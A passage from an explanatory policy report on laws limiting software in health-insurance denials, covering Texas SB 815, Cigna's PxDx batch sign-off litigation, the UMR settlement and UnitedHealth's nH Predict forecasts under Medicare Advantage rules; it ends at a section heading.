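The legislative analyses of SB 815 are of little help in interpreting it. Legislative staff in Texas publish an analysis with each version of a bill, and courts sometimes consult these when a text is ambiguous. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) of the committee substitute describes the purpose as banning the use of AI algorithms "as the sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care, but a few paragraphs later it summarises a text that barred software from assisting in a denial in any way. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) of the final bill, dated June 3, opens with the same statement of purpose.

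Both documents label the passage as the author's original statement of intent, so staff most likely copied it from the first draft. An insurer could still cite it as evidence that the legislature only ever meant to restrict sole reliance. That argument is weak, because the same passage accompanied a draft that plainly restricted more than sole reliance.

The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* for the House committee also describes a ban on AI as the sole basis of a denial. It is harder to dismiss because it has its own statement of purpose, based on what the bill's sponsor told the members, and because House members read it beside the final wording. But it also reports that the bill allows only licensed professionals to determine medical necessity, a provision the Senate had already removed. Staff seem to have described the bill's original aims without checking them against the amended text.

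### What the insurance department added

In May 2026, the Texas Department of Insurance proposed rules to implement SB 815 and several unrelated laws. The department's public summary, *Goldcard and Utilization Review Rule Updates*, doesn't mention AI and refers only to "small changes" that match other new laws, which is a fair description of the changes for SB 815.

Texas rules already required agents to refer every potential denial to a suitably qualified provider, who alone could decide it. The Texas Department of Insurance's proposal adds a phrase before this requirement to make it "consistent with" the new prohibition. This ties the prohibition to the person who decides, which slightly favours the view that software may advise. The explanatory text paraphrases the law as a ban on using an automated system "to make" a denial and omits "wholly or partly".

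The proposal defines neither "make" nor "partly", and it offers no examples of "administrative support". The department also did not propose amending its existing section of definitions for health-plan reviews.

The proposal's most useful addition is a requirement that denial letters to patients give the name or National Provider Identifier (a number that identifies an individual clinician) of the person who made the decision. Agents already had to state that person's professional specialty. The department presented the change as a transparency measure and did not attribute it to SB 815. It may still do more to expose batch sign-off than the wording of the ban, because anyone who collects denial letters could count how many one physician issued in a day. An identifier doesn't prove that the physician read anything, but an implausibly high count would be a reason to investigate.

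SB 815 itself made a smaller change to the denial letter. Insurers must now both describe the screening criteria behind a denial and give their source; previously, either was enough. Neither change requires insurers to tell patients whether software was used in the decision. The Senate removed a provision that would have required this, which leaves a patient who suspects a violation with little evidence to give the regulator.

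The department filed its adoption of the rules on November 9, 2026, and they took effect on November 29, according to its list of *Proposed and Adopted Rules for 2026* (2026).

### The case for keeping software out of denials

Doctors and hospitals provided most of the support for SB 815. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) for the Senate hearing on February 27 shows the Texas Medical Association, the Texas Hospital Association and more than a dozen other medical and hospital groups in favour. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas and the Texas Association of Health Plans, which represents insurers, opposed the bill. The committee issued its substitute after that hearing, so these groups were not necessarily endorsing the strict version. Several physician groups registered support again at the House hearing in April, when the bill had its final wording, according to the Texas Legislature's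 *Witness List* (2025) for that hearing.

Zeke Silva, a San Antonio radiologist, testified for the medical association that technology could assist with administrative work while "properly licensed and qualified" people made the denials, as West reports in *TMA Testifies to Block AI Use in Prior Auth*. This is a good argument for putting a clinician in charge, but it supports a review duty as much as a prohibition. An advocate of prohibition has to explain why a qualified clinician shouldn't see what the software recommends.

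The best explanation is that a prohibition is easier to enforce. If a law forbids insurers to show a reviewer any software recommendation to deny, an inspector can check compliance by looking at the reviewer's screen and the software's settings and logs. Under a sole-basis rule, the inspector has to find out what the physician read and whether it could have changed the outcome, and the physician may not remember one file among thousands. A clear prohibition also helps the insurer, because its engineers can build a compliant system without guessing how a court will interpret "basis".

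A prohibition also prevents the insurer from shifting blame to the reviewer. Under a sole-basis rule, an insurer accused of automating denials can produce a physician's signature, and the physician can blame the software for selecting the case. If software is not allowed to contribute to a denial, the signature is no defence, because the insurer breaks the law by giving the physician the recommendation.

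Both arguments apply much better to the committee substitute than to the law Texas passed. If "make" excludes recommendations, an inspector who finds an automated recommendation on a reviewer's screen has not proved a violation.

Insurers' strongest reply is that Texas law already addressed the problem. In its written testimony, *Senate Bill 815* (2025), the Texas Association of Health Plans agreed that no plan should rely solely on AI to deny a request. It pointed out that Texas already required a licensed physician to review each denial personally, and quoted the insurance department as saying it was "not aware of any plans that are using A.I. to deny claims". On this view, another prohibition would add legal risk without protecting anyone.

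Doctors disputed the facts. Scott Hecox, a hand surgeon, told the television station KXXV that AI pauses or denies claims "without any kind of human intervention or review". He was describing the practice in general, and neither side offered data on how often it happens. The department's statement is weak evidence too, since the bill's supporters complained that the department lacked clear authority to monitor insurers' use of AI. The statement also addresses only workflow A, because a rule that a physician must issue the denial doesn't stop an insurer from sending that physician a list to sign.

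### The case against

The insurers' association argued that new restrictions could take away real benefits. One plan reported approving requests up to 1,400 times faster with AI, and the association cited possible savings of 25% in administrative expenses and 11% in medical costs. It also wanted to keep software that searches millions of claims for signs of fraud.

Most of this isn't an argument against a prohibition limited to denials. Both later versions of SB 815 let insurers automate approvals and exempted fraud detection. The projected fall in medical costs is more contentious, because a plan can lower those costs by catching fraud or by paying for less care. Doctors would want to know how much of the saving came from denials.

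Texas Policy Research, a think tank, also opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Its paper *SB 815* cites compliance costs and the lack of data on how widely insurers use AI in claims decisions. The paper's account of the committee substitute is unreliable, though, because it describes a shift from restriction to disclosure when the text had tightened the restriction.

A more basic objection is that people also deny care wrongly. A reviewer without software can overlook the note about cancer, apply an outdated guideline or become careless late in the day, and the insurer saves just as much money from the mistake. A prohibition removes only one source of wrong denials. The experiments discussed later address how often reviewers make such errors and whether software helps them.

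Supporters of a ban can answer that individual reviewers make less uniform mistakes. One faulty model can reject every patient with the same unusual history, whereas several physicians will probably not all overlook it. Texas rules also require the insurer, before it issues a denial, to offer the patient's doctor a discussion with a physician about the clinical basis. A physician who formed the judgement personally can explain it. But the argument about uniform mistakes is limited, because an insurer can give all its reviewers the same bad guideline and get equally uniform mistakes without software.

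A strict prohibition may also eliminate checks that would protect patients. Suppose a program checks each draft denial for evidence the physician missed. If it finds a history of cancer, it prevents a wrong denial. If it finds nothing, the physician signs with more confidence, so the program has arguably helped make the denial. The committee substitute would have put the insurer at risk for using it. Lawmakers could solve this by allowing software to present reasons for approval but never reasons for denial. The reviewer would still learn something when the program found no reason to approve, but much less than from a recommendation to deny.

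Insurers have kept making this argument since the law took effect. In August 2026, the Texas Association of Health Plans' *TAHPs Interim Testimony to House Public Health on AI* (2026) urged legislators not to "restrict AI as a tool" and to regulate high-risk decisions instead of day-to-day use. By the association's figures, 46% of US hospitals and health systems use AI for billing, coding and claims, and Texas doesn't require them to disclose when AI shapes a bill. If hospitals use software to justify higher charges, insurers want to use software to examine those charges. This is a reasonable argument for letting insurers check bills, but it is much less persuasive for decisions about medical necessity, where a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated. A denial of care is also the kind of high-risk decision that the association says states should regulate.

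Insurers can respond to a prohibition by moving the software into permitted work, which is the hardest problem for the prohibition's supporters. "Administrative support" could mean turning faxes into text, which is harmless, or sorting requests by how likely they are to fail and summarising each file for the reviewer. The Senate's floor amendment made this move easier. The committee's definition of an automated decision system included software that "supports" a decision, and the amendment deleted that word. A program that only organises evidence may therefore fall outside both the prohibition and the commissioner's new power to audit.

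The committee's wording would have closed this gap, but it would have been hard to apply, because almost any software assists in a denial in some way, including the search box that a physician uses to find the word "physiotherapy" in a long record. A regulator would have had to decide which kinds of assistance to ignore, and the rule would have become another matter of degree instead of a clear line. A ban on recommendations to deny is easier to define and inspect, but it doesn't cover summaries. If a program condenses 200 pages into one and omits the cancer, a conscientious physician who relies on that page may refuse the scan even though the program never recommended a denial.

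## Cigna's PxDx: physicians who signed denials in batches

Whether batch sign-off is legal matters in practice because Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, has allegedly used it for hundreds of thousands of denials. In Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", software picks out claims that don't fit the company's coverage rules and a company physician approves the denials. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, described the system in a March 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, and patients sued within months.

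### From billing code to denial letter

PxDx checks bills after treatment, so it is a form of retrospective review. Suppose a patient with bone pain has a blood test for vitamin D. The claim goes through these steps:

1. The doctor's office bills Cigna using one code for the procedure (the blood test) and another for the diagnosis that prompted it.
2. Software checks whether the procedure is on the PxDx list of about 50 relatively cheap tests and treatments.
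3. If it is, the software compares the diagnosis code with the diagnoses for which Cigna's coverage policy accepts that procedure. More than 200 diagnoses justify a vitamin D test.
4. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the software sends the claim to a medical director, a physician whom Cigna employs to review claims.
5. The medical director signs off the denial, and Cigna writes to the patient that the test was not medically necessary.

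Former employees told ProPublica that in the last step, medical directors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, estimating that 50 denials took 10 seconds. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, explained that Cigna had found it less expensive to pay for a cheap test than to check the claim. Ordinarily a nurse screens a claim before a medical director reviews it, and each denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process. PxDx lowered that cost enough to make denying claims for cheap tests financially worthwhile.

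According to an internal presentation from 2014 obtained by ProPublica, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. They acknowledged that patients might pay more out of pocket, but added the test to the list.

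### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

According to the internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours for all the doctors together. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which took about 40 hours at the average speed. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

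The average review time is too low for many of the reviews to have been much longer. If the directors had spent two minutes on 1% of the claims, they would have used all 100 hours and had no time for the other 99%. So if the figure is accurate, almost no patient received a review long enough for a physician to read a medical record.

Cigna called the 1.2-second average inaccurate but offered no alternative figure in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit set out their positions. The monthly totals for individual directors come from a Cigna spreadsheet with a column headed "PxDx". Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that these were counts of denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

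Few patients were likely to get a second review. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, less than half the rate in Medicare Advantage. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed he was deficient. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

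This case shows that a check comparing two codes can miss a good reason for a test, and that the reason may be in a record the first reviewer reportedly never saw. One case can't show how often PxDx denials were wrong.

### Cigna's account

Cigna presents PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* reports that the company automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the system, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. These percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count, since if the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, Cigna would have put about five million claims through PxDx in those two months. But a high approval rate doesn't show how carefully a physician reviewed the claims that failed.

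The company also says that PxDx never prevents treatment, because the review takes place afterwards. Its examples of procedures on the list are dermabrasion, chemical peels and vitamin D screening, which it describes as too simple to need prior authorization. If the software finds a mismatch, the doctor can appeal or resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code.

According to Cigna, most patients pay nothing extra when a service is denied through PxDx, because doctors in its network should not bill them for it. The doctor bears the loss instead. Patients who go outside the network do not have this protection, and the 2014 presentation shows that Cigna expected some patients to pay more.

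Cigna denies having a financial motive, saying that savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. The claim about savings is most plausible for self-insured plans, where the employer pays for care. Muney told ProPublica that PxDx had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars", which he considered good for everyone if the care was unnecessary.

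Cigna also says its process is largely based on one used by Medicare's administrator, CMS, which also refuses claims without an appropriate diagnosis code and doesn't let the doctor discuss the refusal with a physician. ProPublica reported that the Medicare and Medicaid system, unlike Cigna's, blocks claims with coding errors but doesn't reject them on medical grounds. Cigna could perhaps have treated its own mismatches as coding errors too, but it told patients that their care was medically unnecessary, a judgement that many states require a physician to make.

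Cigna also denies that PxDx is an algorithm. In a July 2023 press release, it described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm" (Cigna Healthcare, 2023), and it repeated the denial in its formal answer to the patients' complaint (Cigna, 2025). In computing, an algorithm is any fixed procedure for getting from an input to a result, so comparing a code with a list is one. The denial is easier to defend if Cigna means that PxDx doesn't learn from data or make predictions.

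In the same answer, Cigna admits that it has used the PxDx process "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary". It therefore can't easily argue that PxDx only sorts paperwork. It can still argue that the process includes a physician who makes the determination.

Cigna said in the scheduling report that medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and approve the denial if they agree that the service was unnecessary. Cigna did not mention the patient's medical record.

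### Why "pushes the button" was not enough

Patients filed *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* in a California federal court in July 2023. The court ruled on their third amended complaint, from June 2024, which named six plaintiffs covered by workplace plans that Cigna administered. They relied mainly on ERISA, the federal law on workplace benefits. Under ERISA, a company that decides a plan's claims is generally a fiduciary, which means it must act prudently, serve the members' interest, and follow the plan's documents.

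The policies provided that medical necessity would be determined "by a Medical Director", and the patients alleged that Cigna broke this promise by having the software decide instead. Cigna answered that a medical director had made every decision, since the patients themselves alleged that doctors used the software to deny claims.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed on March 31. He assumed in Cigna's favour that the plan gave it discretion to interpret the wording, so he could overrule only an unreasonable interpretation. He still held that Cigna could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because that reading conflicted with the plan's plain language.

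Drozd compared it with an earlier disability insurance case in which a court refused to read a policy so literally that only someone "essentially non-conscious" would count as totally disabled. Both readings fit some of the words but leave the promise almost worthless.

Drozd reached the same conclusion on a California statute that lets only a physician or another competent licensed professional deny requests as medically unnecessary. If the allegations were true, the algorithm denied the claims. He added that, as alleged, doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm. The statute predates California's 2024 provisions on AI, so the patients didn't need a law specifically about software. He did not discuss whether a bill for completed treatment counts as a "request for authorization", the statute's term, and Cigna may raise that later.

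The patients lost much of the rest of their case:

| Claim | Survived for | Dismissed for |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits owed under the plan (ERISA) | Nobody | All six patients |
| Breach of fiduciary duty (ERISA) | Dababneh, Rentsch, Abbas | Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow |
| Unlawful business practice (California) | Dababneh, Abbas | Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow, Rentsch |

Drozd dismissed the claim for benefits because no patient had identified a specific plan term that entitled them to the treatment. Cigna overstated this part of the ruling in the scheduling report, describing it as a finding that nothing in the plans "prohibits the use of a system like PxDx". On the next pages of the ruling, Drozd held that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of the promise about medical directors.

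Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, and two other patients could not sue over PxDx because Cigna showed that it had not used PxDx on their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that each PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the codes and the policy, and that these three patients had no such letters. The patients suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of the system but offered no evidence of this.

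Randall Rentsch alleges that Cigna refused to pay for four epidural injections for a pinched nerve, which are more serious treatments than the examples Cigna gives. His California claim was too late because, by his own account, he had received a letter that mentioned PxDx in 2016. His fiduciary claim survived because its time limit depends on when he actually knew of the violation, and he says he learned how PxDx worked only from ProPublica's article.

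Except for the ruling on the three patients without letters, this was all a decision on the pleadings, in which a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim or that the software made the decisions. Cigna can still win by proving that its directors actually reviewed the claims, but unless the ruling changes, showing only that a director clicked will not be enough.

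The ruling also separates how Cigna made its decision from whether the decision was correct. To win on the fiduciary claim, Samantha Dababneh, who sought coverage for a vitamin D test, has to prove that Cigna didn't give her the kind of decision the plan promised. She doesn't have to prove that the test was necessary. If she wins, the court could order Cigna to change how it handles claims, though it might not order Cigna to pay for the test.

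### Where the lawsuits stand

The patients chose not to amend their complaint again, and the case moved on to gathering evidence. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). That filing lists only Dababneh and Rentsch as plaintiffs, so Dababneh is the only one of the six still pursuing the California claim.

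No court has yet decided whether the two patients can represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. To allow this, the judge must certify a class, which requires the members' claims to have enough in common. The parties proposed that the patients request certification on October 29, 2026, that Cigna respond in January 2027 and that the patients reply in March. Under the previous schedule, the filings would have ended in February 2027 and the trial would have been that November.

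The patients argue that the case suits a class action because Cigna applied one process to everybody. Cigna replies that the reason for a denial varies by service and by claim, that some members appealed and others didn't, and that many never owed their doctors anything. These differences matter a great deal for compensation but less for an order to change the process, because if directors signed denials without reviewing them, they treated all the claims in a batch the same way.

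A second proposed class action, *Snyder v. Cigna*, has been in a Connecticut federal court since November 2, 2023, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The plaintiffs seek to represent everyone in the country whose claims Cigna reviewed with PxDx. Cigna told Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, that the case was a baseless "copycat suit" and that it had not used PxDx on the claim in question. In March 2024, Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case.

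The two cases now share much of their evidence. Lawyers are searching the same employees' files, and each Cigna witness is to testify only once for both. The parties scheduled testimony from the last of the company's official representatives for October 13–15, 2026.

### The government's case against UMR

The Labor Department used the same federal law against UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that allegedly denied claims with no clinician involved. UMR processes claims for employers with self-insured plans. The department's complaint (US Department of Labor, 2023) accused UMR of denying emergency-room claims "based solely on diagnosis codes". Healthcare Dive reported that UMR allegedly denied claims without further review if the diagnosis was not on one of its lists of emergencies.

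The law required a different test, based on whether a sensible person without medical training would have thought the symptoms were an emergency. Someone with chest pain may reasonably go to hospital and learn that the cause is indigestion. A list of final diagnoses will wrongly exclude that visit, even if software applies the list accurately.

UMR's alleged handling of urine drug tests was even cruder and required hardly any technology. The plans required UMR to decide whether each test was medically necessary, but the department accused it of applying "no standard" and denying every claim for about three years, starting in 2015.

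On February 7, 2025, the department asked a court to approve a settlement in which UMR agreed to pay at least $20.25 million. Patients were to receive $68.85 for each eligible drug-test claim, plus up to $103.27 if they supplied documentation, and UMR was to reprocess the emergency claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Settles With Labor Department for $20 Million* (2025). The denials affected at least 2,136 plans, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*, which also quotes a response that the processes were "no longer in place".

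The case settled, so no judge ruled on whether UMR had broken the law, but it is still a useful precedent for regulators. State AI laws generally can't regulate self-insured plans, but the Labor Department can. It alleged that UMR's bulk denials breached the duties to act prudently and to follow the plan documents. Its case depended on whether UMR had applied the right standard to each claim, so it did not need to prove that UMR had used AI.

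ERISA's protection depends partly on what a plan promises. An employer or insurer could respond to the *Kisting-Leung* ruling by removing the words "by a Medical Director" from future plans. Members would still be protected by the duty of prudence and the right to a "full and fair" review, but these are vaguer than a promise that a physician will decide.

### PxDx under the two readings of "sole basis"

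Neither case tested a sole-basis rule. Nebraska's might not apply to PxDx, which uses a fixed list of codes and reviews claims only after treatment. A law written to address automated denials may therefore not cover the best-known example of batch sign-off. The comparison is still useful for a sole-basis rule that would cover such software.

On the formal reading, any human step counts as a further basis, so PxDx complies if a medical director approved each denial and could have withheld approval. On this reading, neither the 1.2-second average nor Muney's remark to ProPublica that PxDx claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse" is relevant. To prove a breach, a regulator would need evidence that no director approved a denial or that the director couldn't have refused it. It might find in the system logs that Cigna sent letters before a director approved them, or that the software added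 signatures itself. It might also find that the screen gave directors no way to remove a claim from a batch, so they couldn't refuse it.

Under the substantive reading, the physician must contribute their own reason for the denial, and PxDx would probably fail that requirement even if Cigna's account is accurate. The software has already compared the procedure code, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy. A director who compares them again may catch a software fault but adds no new reason for the denial. The "other basic information" could make a difference, depending on what it includes, but two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even details such as the patient's gender.

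Under Cigna's policies, these services count as necessary only for certain diagnoses, so Cigna could argue that nothing else in the medical record matters if the diagnosis isn't on the list. But Cigna also invites doctors to resubmit claims with an updated diagnosis code, so the first code doesn't always describe the patient fully. Cigna also says its directors would reverse a denial on appeal if they received information showing that the service was necessary. Some of that information may have been in the patient's record from the start.

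On this reading, a regulator could prove a breach by showing that directors had no access to medical records during the first review, or had access but didn't use it. The best evidence would be logs of which files they opened, along with the time they spent on each claim and any instructions about speed. ProPublica reported that Cigna sent its directors monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had cleared. The number of flagged claims that directors approved before any appeal would also be useful evidence. A number near zero would be suspicious, though it could also mean that the software was usually right.

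Drozd's ruling supports the substantive approach but doesn't settle the matter, because he was interpreting a promise that a medical director would make the decision and a law that reserved denials to licensed professionals. Both specify who must decide. A sole-basis rule requires only that the decision have some basis besides the software, which is easier for an insurer to satisfy.

If Cigna had to fully review every mismatch, it would probably pay many of the claims or ask doctors for corrected codes rather than conduct hundreds of thousands of reviews. If a denial costs a few hundred dollars to process and saves about $135, as with the nerve test, the company loses money by denying the claim. Patients like van Terheyden would be spared months of appeals, but employers and other members would pay for some unnecessary tests, which Muney's team designed PxDx to avoid.

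## UnitedHealth's nH Predict: a forecast that staff were allegedly expected to follow

Clinicians at UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, reviewed patients' cases, but the company allegedly expected them to reach the answer that software had predicted. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, allegedly denied claims without opening the files. The practice alleged at UnitedHealth is workflow C, which a sole-basis rule may not forbid.

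The nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which manages such care for Medicare Advantage insurers. NaviHealth began reviewing stays for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020.

Patients and bereaved families sued UnitedHealth in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. The case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to the industry critic Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

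### What nH Predict estimates

The dispute centres on skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing or rehabilitation to people too unwell to go straight home from hospital. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict estimates a patient's medical needs, length of stay and discharge date by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million.

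UnitedHealth describes the output similarly. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) cites written testimony from a company witness, Allysia Druga. She lists the estimated length of stay, expected gains in function, intensity of therapy, help the patient will need after discharge and risk of readmission to hospital. The software also shows where similar patients went when they left.

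Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other things, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient there. A forecast of 17 days describes how long similar patients tend to stay, so it can't establish whether a particular patient still meets that test on day 17 or can safely climb the stairs at home.

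The lengths of past stays are also an imperfect record of what patients needed. If a patient went home because an insurer stopped paying, the data would show a short stay. For the same reason, the forecasts are hard to check afterwards. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day and the patient leaves, the prediction looks accurate.

### From forecast to denial, in UnitedHealth's account

The company's witnesses describe these steps for a patient already in a nursing facility:

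1. A care coordinator, who is a licensed professional such as a nurse or physiotherapist, uses the forecast to plan the discharge, for example by arranging home care.
2. The coordinator sets a date to review whether the stay is still medically necessary. The forecast helps with the choice of date, but the coordinator has the final say.
3. On that date, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators can't deny coverage.
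4. The medical director compares the patient's clinical information with Medicare's criteria and decides, without relying on nH Predict.

About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays and another 460 on prior authorization. About 122 medical directors decide the cases that coordinators refer to them. Druga also testified that coordinators have not used nH Predict for prior authorization since May 2023. UnitedHealth does not explain the change in its filing, but it came soon after new federal rules and the first press investigation of the software.

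Even in this account, the forecast can affect the outcome, because a short forecast may bring the review forward and each review is an opportunity for the insurer to stop paying. Regular reassessment is a normal part of such care, so an early review does not prove that the insurer acted improperly. But the company's claim that the forecast plays no part in denials is true only of the last step.

### Evidence that staff had to follow the forecast

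The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth set a target to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions. UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

These allegations come largely from STAT, a health-news outlet whose articles the complaint cites in footnotes, so the lawsuit doesn't independently confirm the reporting. According to Ars Technica, documents that STAT obtained show a target of 3% in 2022 and 1% in 2023. A former case manager named Lynch told STAT that naviHealth fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

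STAT's *Denied by AI* describes the 1% figure as an "overall target". Applying it to a single patient would make little sense, because 1% of a 17-day forecast is about four hours. If a coordinator has 30 patients with 17-day forecasts, the total is 510 days, and a 1% margin allows about five extra days for the whole group. One patient who needs another week would exceed that margin unless another patient left earlier than forecast.

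A coordinator under that pressure still couldn't deny care, but could refer more cases to a physician instead of approving more days. The patient's main protection would then be the physician's freedom to disagree. STAT found that physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued for more time, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

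The STAT reporters Ross and Herman obtained the records of a patient named Walter, which contain the most specific evidence about a physician. Two days before her denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the forecast of 16.6 days while arguing that she had recovered too well to meet Medicare's criteria. This is hard to reconcile with the testimony that medical directors don't rely on nH Predict. However, Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, another naviHealth client, and one case doesn't show a general practice. The physician may also have mentioned the forecast but based the decision on her recovery.

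A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The increase can't be attributed to the software alone, because UnitedHealth had also handed its reviews to naviHealth, which had its own staff and procedures.

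The table separates the plaintiffs' allegations from UnitedHealth's response and from what the court has found.

| Issue | Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth's response | Court finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on denials | Software, in place of physicians | Physicians only (testimony) | None yet |
| Whether physicians rely on the forecast | They do | They don't (testimony) | None yet |
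| Whether staff had to stay within 1% of it | Yes, on pain of dismissal | Denied in its formal answer | None yet |
| Where naviHealth uses the software | Care after hospital in general | Not in rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals (testimony) | Accepted UnitedHealth's evidence in March 2026, for the purpose of document requests |

### The claim of a 90% error rate

The best-known allegation is that nH Predict has "a 90% error rate". Potter reports that it appears in the first paragraph of the complaint and was still circulating on social media as breaking news in September 2026.

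The plaintiffs explain the number in a later paragraph of the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, where they say that more than 90% of denials "are reversed" through internal appeals or before administrative law judges. They make the claim "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't know it first-hand. They don't say how many appeals they counted or over what period. UnitedHealth denies the claim and says it appears to draw on data about other insurers too.

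Even if the number is right, it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. To measure the software's error rate, a researcher would have to compare its forecasts, including the many that never led to a denial, with the care patients turned out to need.

The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. That figure comes from a KFF study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mostly cover people too young for Medicare. For Medicare Advantage, KFF reported an appeal rate of 11.5% and a reversal rate of 80.7% in 2024. Those figures cover every insurer and many kinds of care, so they don't measure nH Predict either. Because most denials were not appealed, the reversal rate reveals little about how many of them were wrong.

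Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal, *r* the reversal rate among those, and *u* the rate at which the remaining denials would have been reversed on appeal. The rate for all denials is then:

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

With the 2024 figures, the first part is 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9.3%. The second part is unknown. The overall rate is 9.3% if every unappealed denial was sound and 97.8% if none was. If the unappealed denials would have been overturned half as often as the appealed ones, it is about 45%. The complaint's figures are even less informative, because a 90% reversal rate among the 0.2% of denials that were appealed is compatible with any overall rate from 0.18% to 99.98%.

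People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so *u* is probably lower than *r*, but nobody knows by how much. Some patients with strong cases will have been too ill or confused to appeal, or had no relative to help them. Independent clinicians could estimate *u* by reviewing a random sample of uncontested denials.

A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong, either. The patient may have become sicker, or the doctor may have sent better records. The plaintiffs also allege two practices that would distort the figure. They say UnitedHealth pays the few claims that reach a court, which would add reversals that reflect legal strategy rather than medical need. They also say it issues a new denial soon after a patient wins, so one patient could account for several reversals.

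The appeal figures are still troubling because even the lowest possible rate for 2024 means that insurers or outside reviewers reversed about 380,000 denials. The patients affected would have gone without cover if no one had appealed for them.

### The Medicare Advantage rules of 2023 and the guidance of 2024

In April 2023, CMS issued rules on how Medicare Advantage insurers must decide whether care is medically necessary. The rules apply to coverage beginning January 1, 2024, so they did not apply to Lokken's earlier denial.

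Section 422.101 of the Medicare regulations requires the insurer to apply Medicare's coverage criteria and lets it add its own only where Medicare's are not fully established. The insurer must also consider whether the care is reasonable and necessary for the individual patient, based on the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes.

Section 422.566 requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review a request before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. Earlier rules also required such a review, but the 2023 version requires the reviewer to have expertise in a field relevant to the service.

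CMS explained how these rules apply to software in a memo to insurers on February 6, 2024. An insurer may use an algorithm to help it decide coverage, but remains responsible for following the rules. The insurer breaks the rules if the algorithm determines coverage from a larger set of data instead of the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations and notes.

The memo's example closely resembles nH Predict. CMS wrote that software may predict how long a patient will stay, but an insurer may not end care based on that prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient's condition against the permitted criteria at the time it plans to stop paying.

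The word "alone" would make this an ordinary sole-basis rule if the memo didn't also require reassessing the patient. That requirement makes the rule much stricter, because the insurer needs an adequate reason to stop paying and can't simply add a weak second reason to the forecast.

State sole-basis rules very likely don't protect Medicare Advantage patients. Under the Medicare Act, federal standards for these plans override state laws, except those on licensing and solvency. A Medicare Advantage patient in Omaha therefore depends on the federal rules, even if Nebraska's LB 77 protects the insurer's other customers.

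### How the federal rules apply to workflow C

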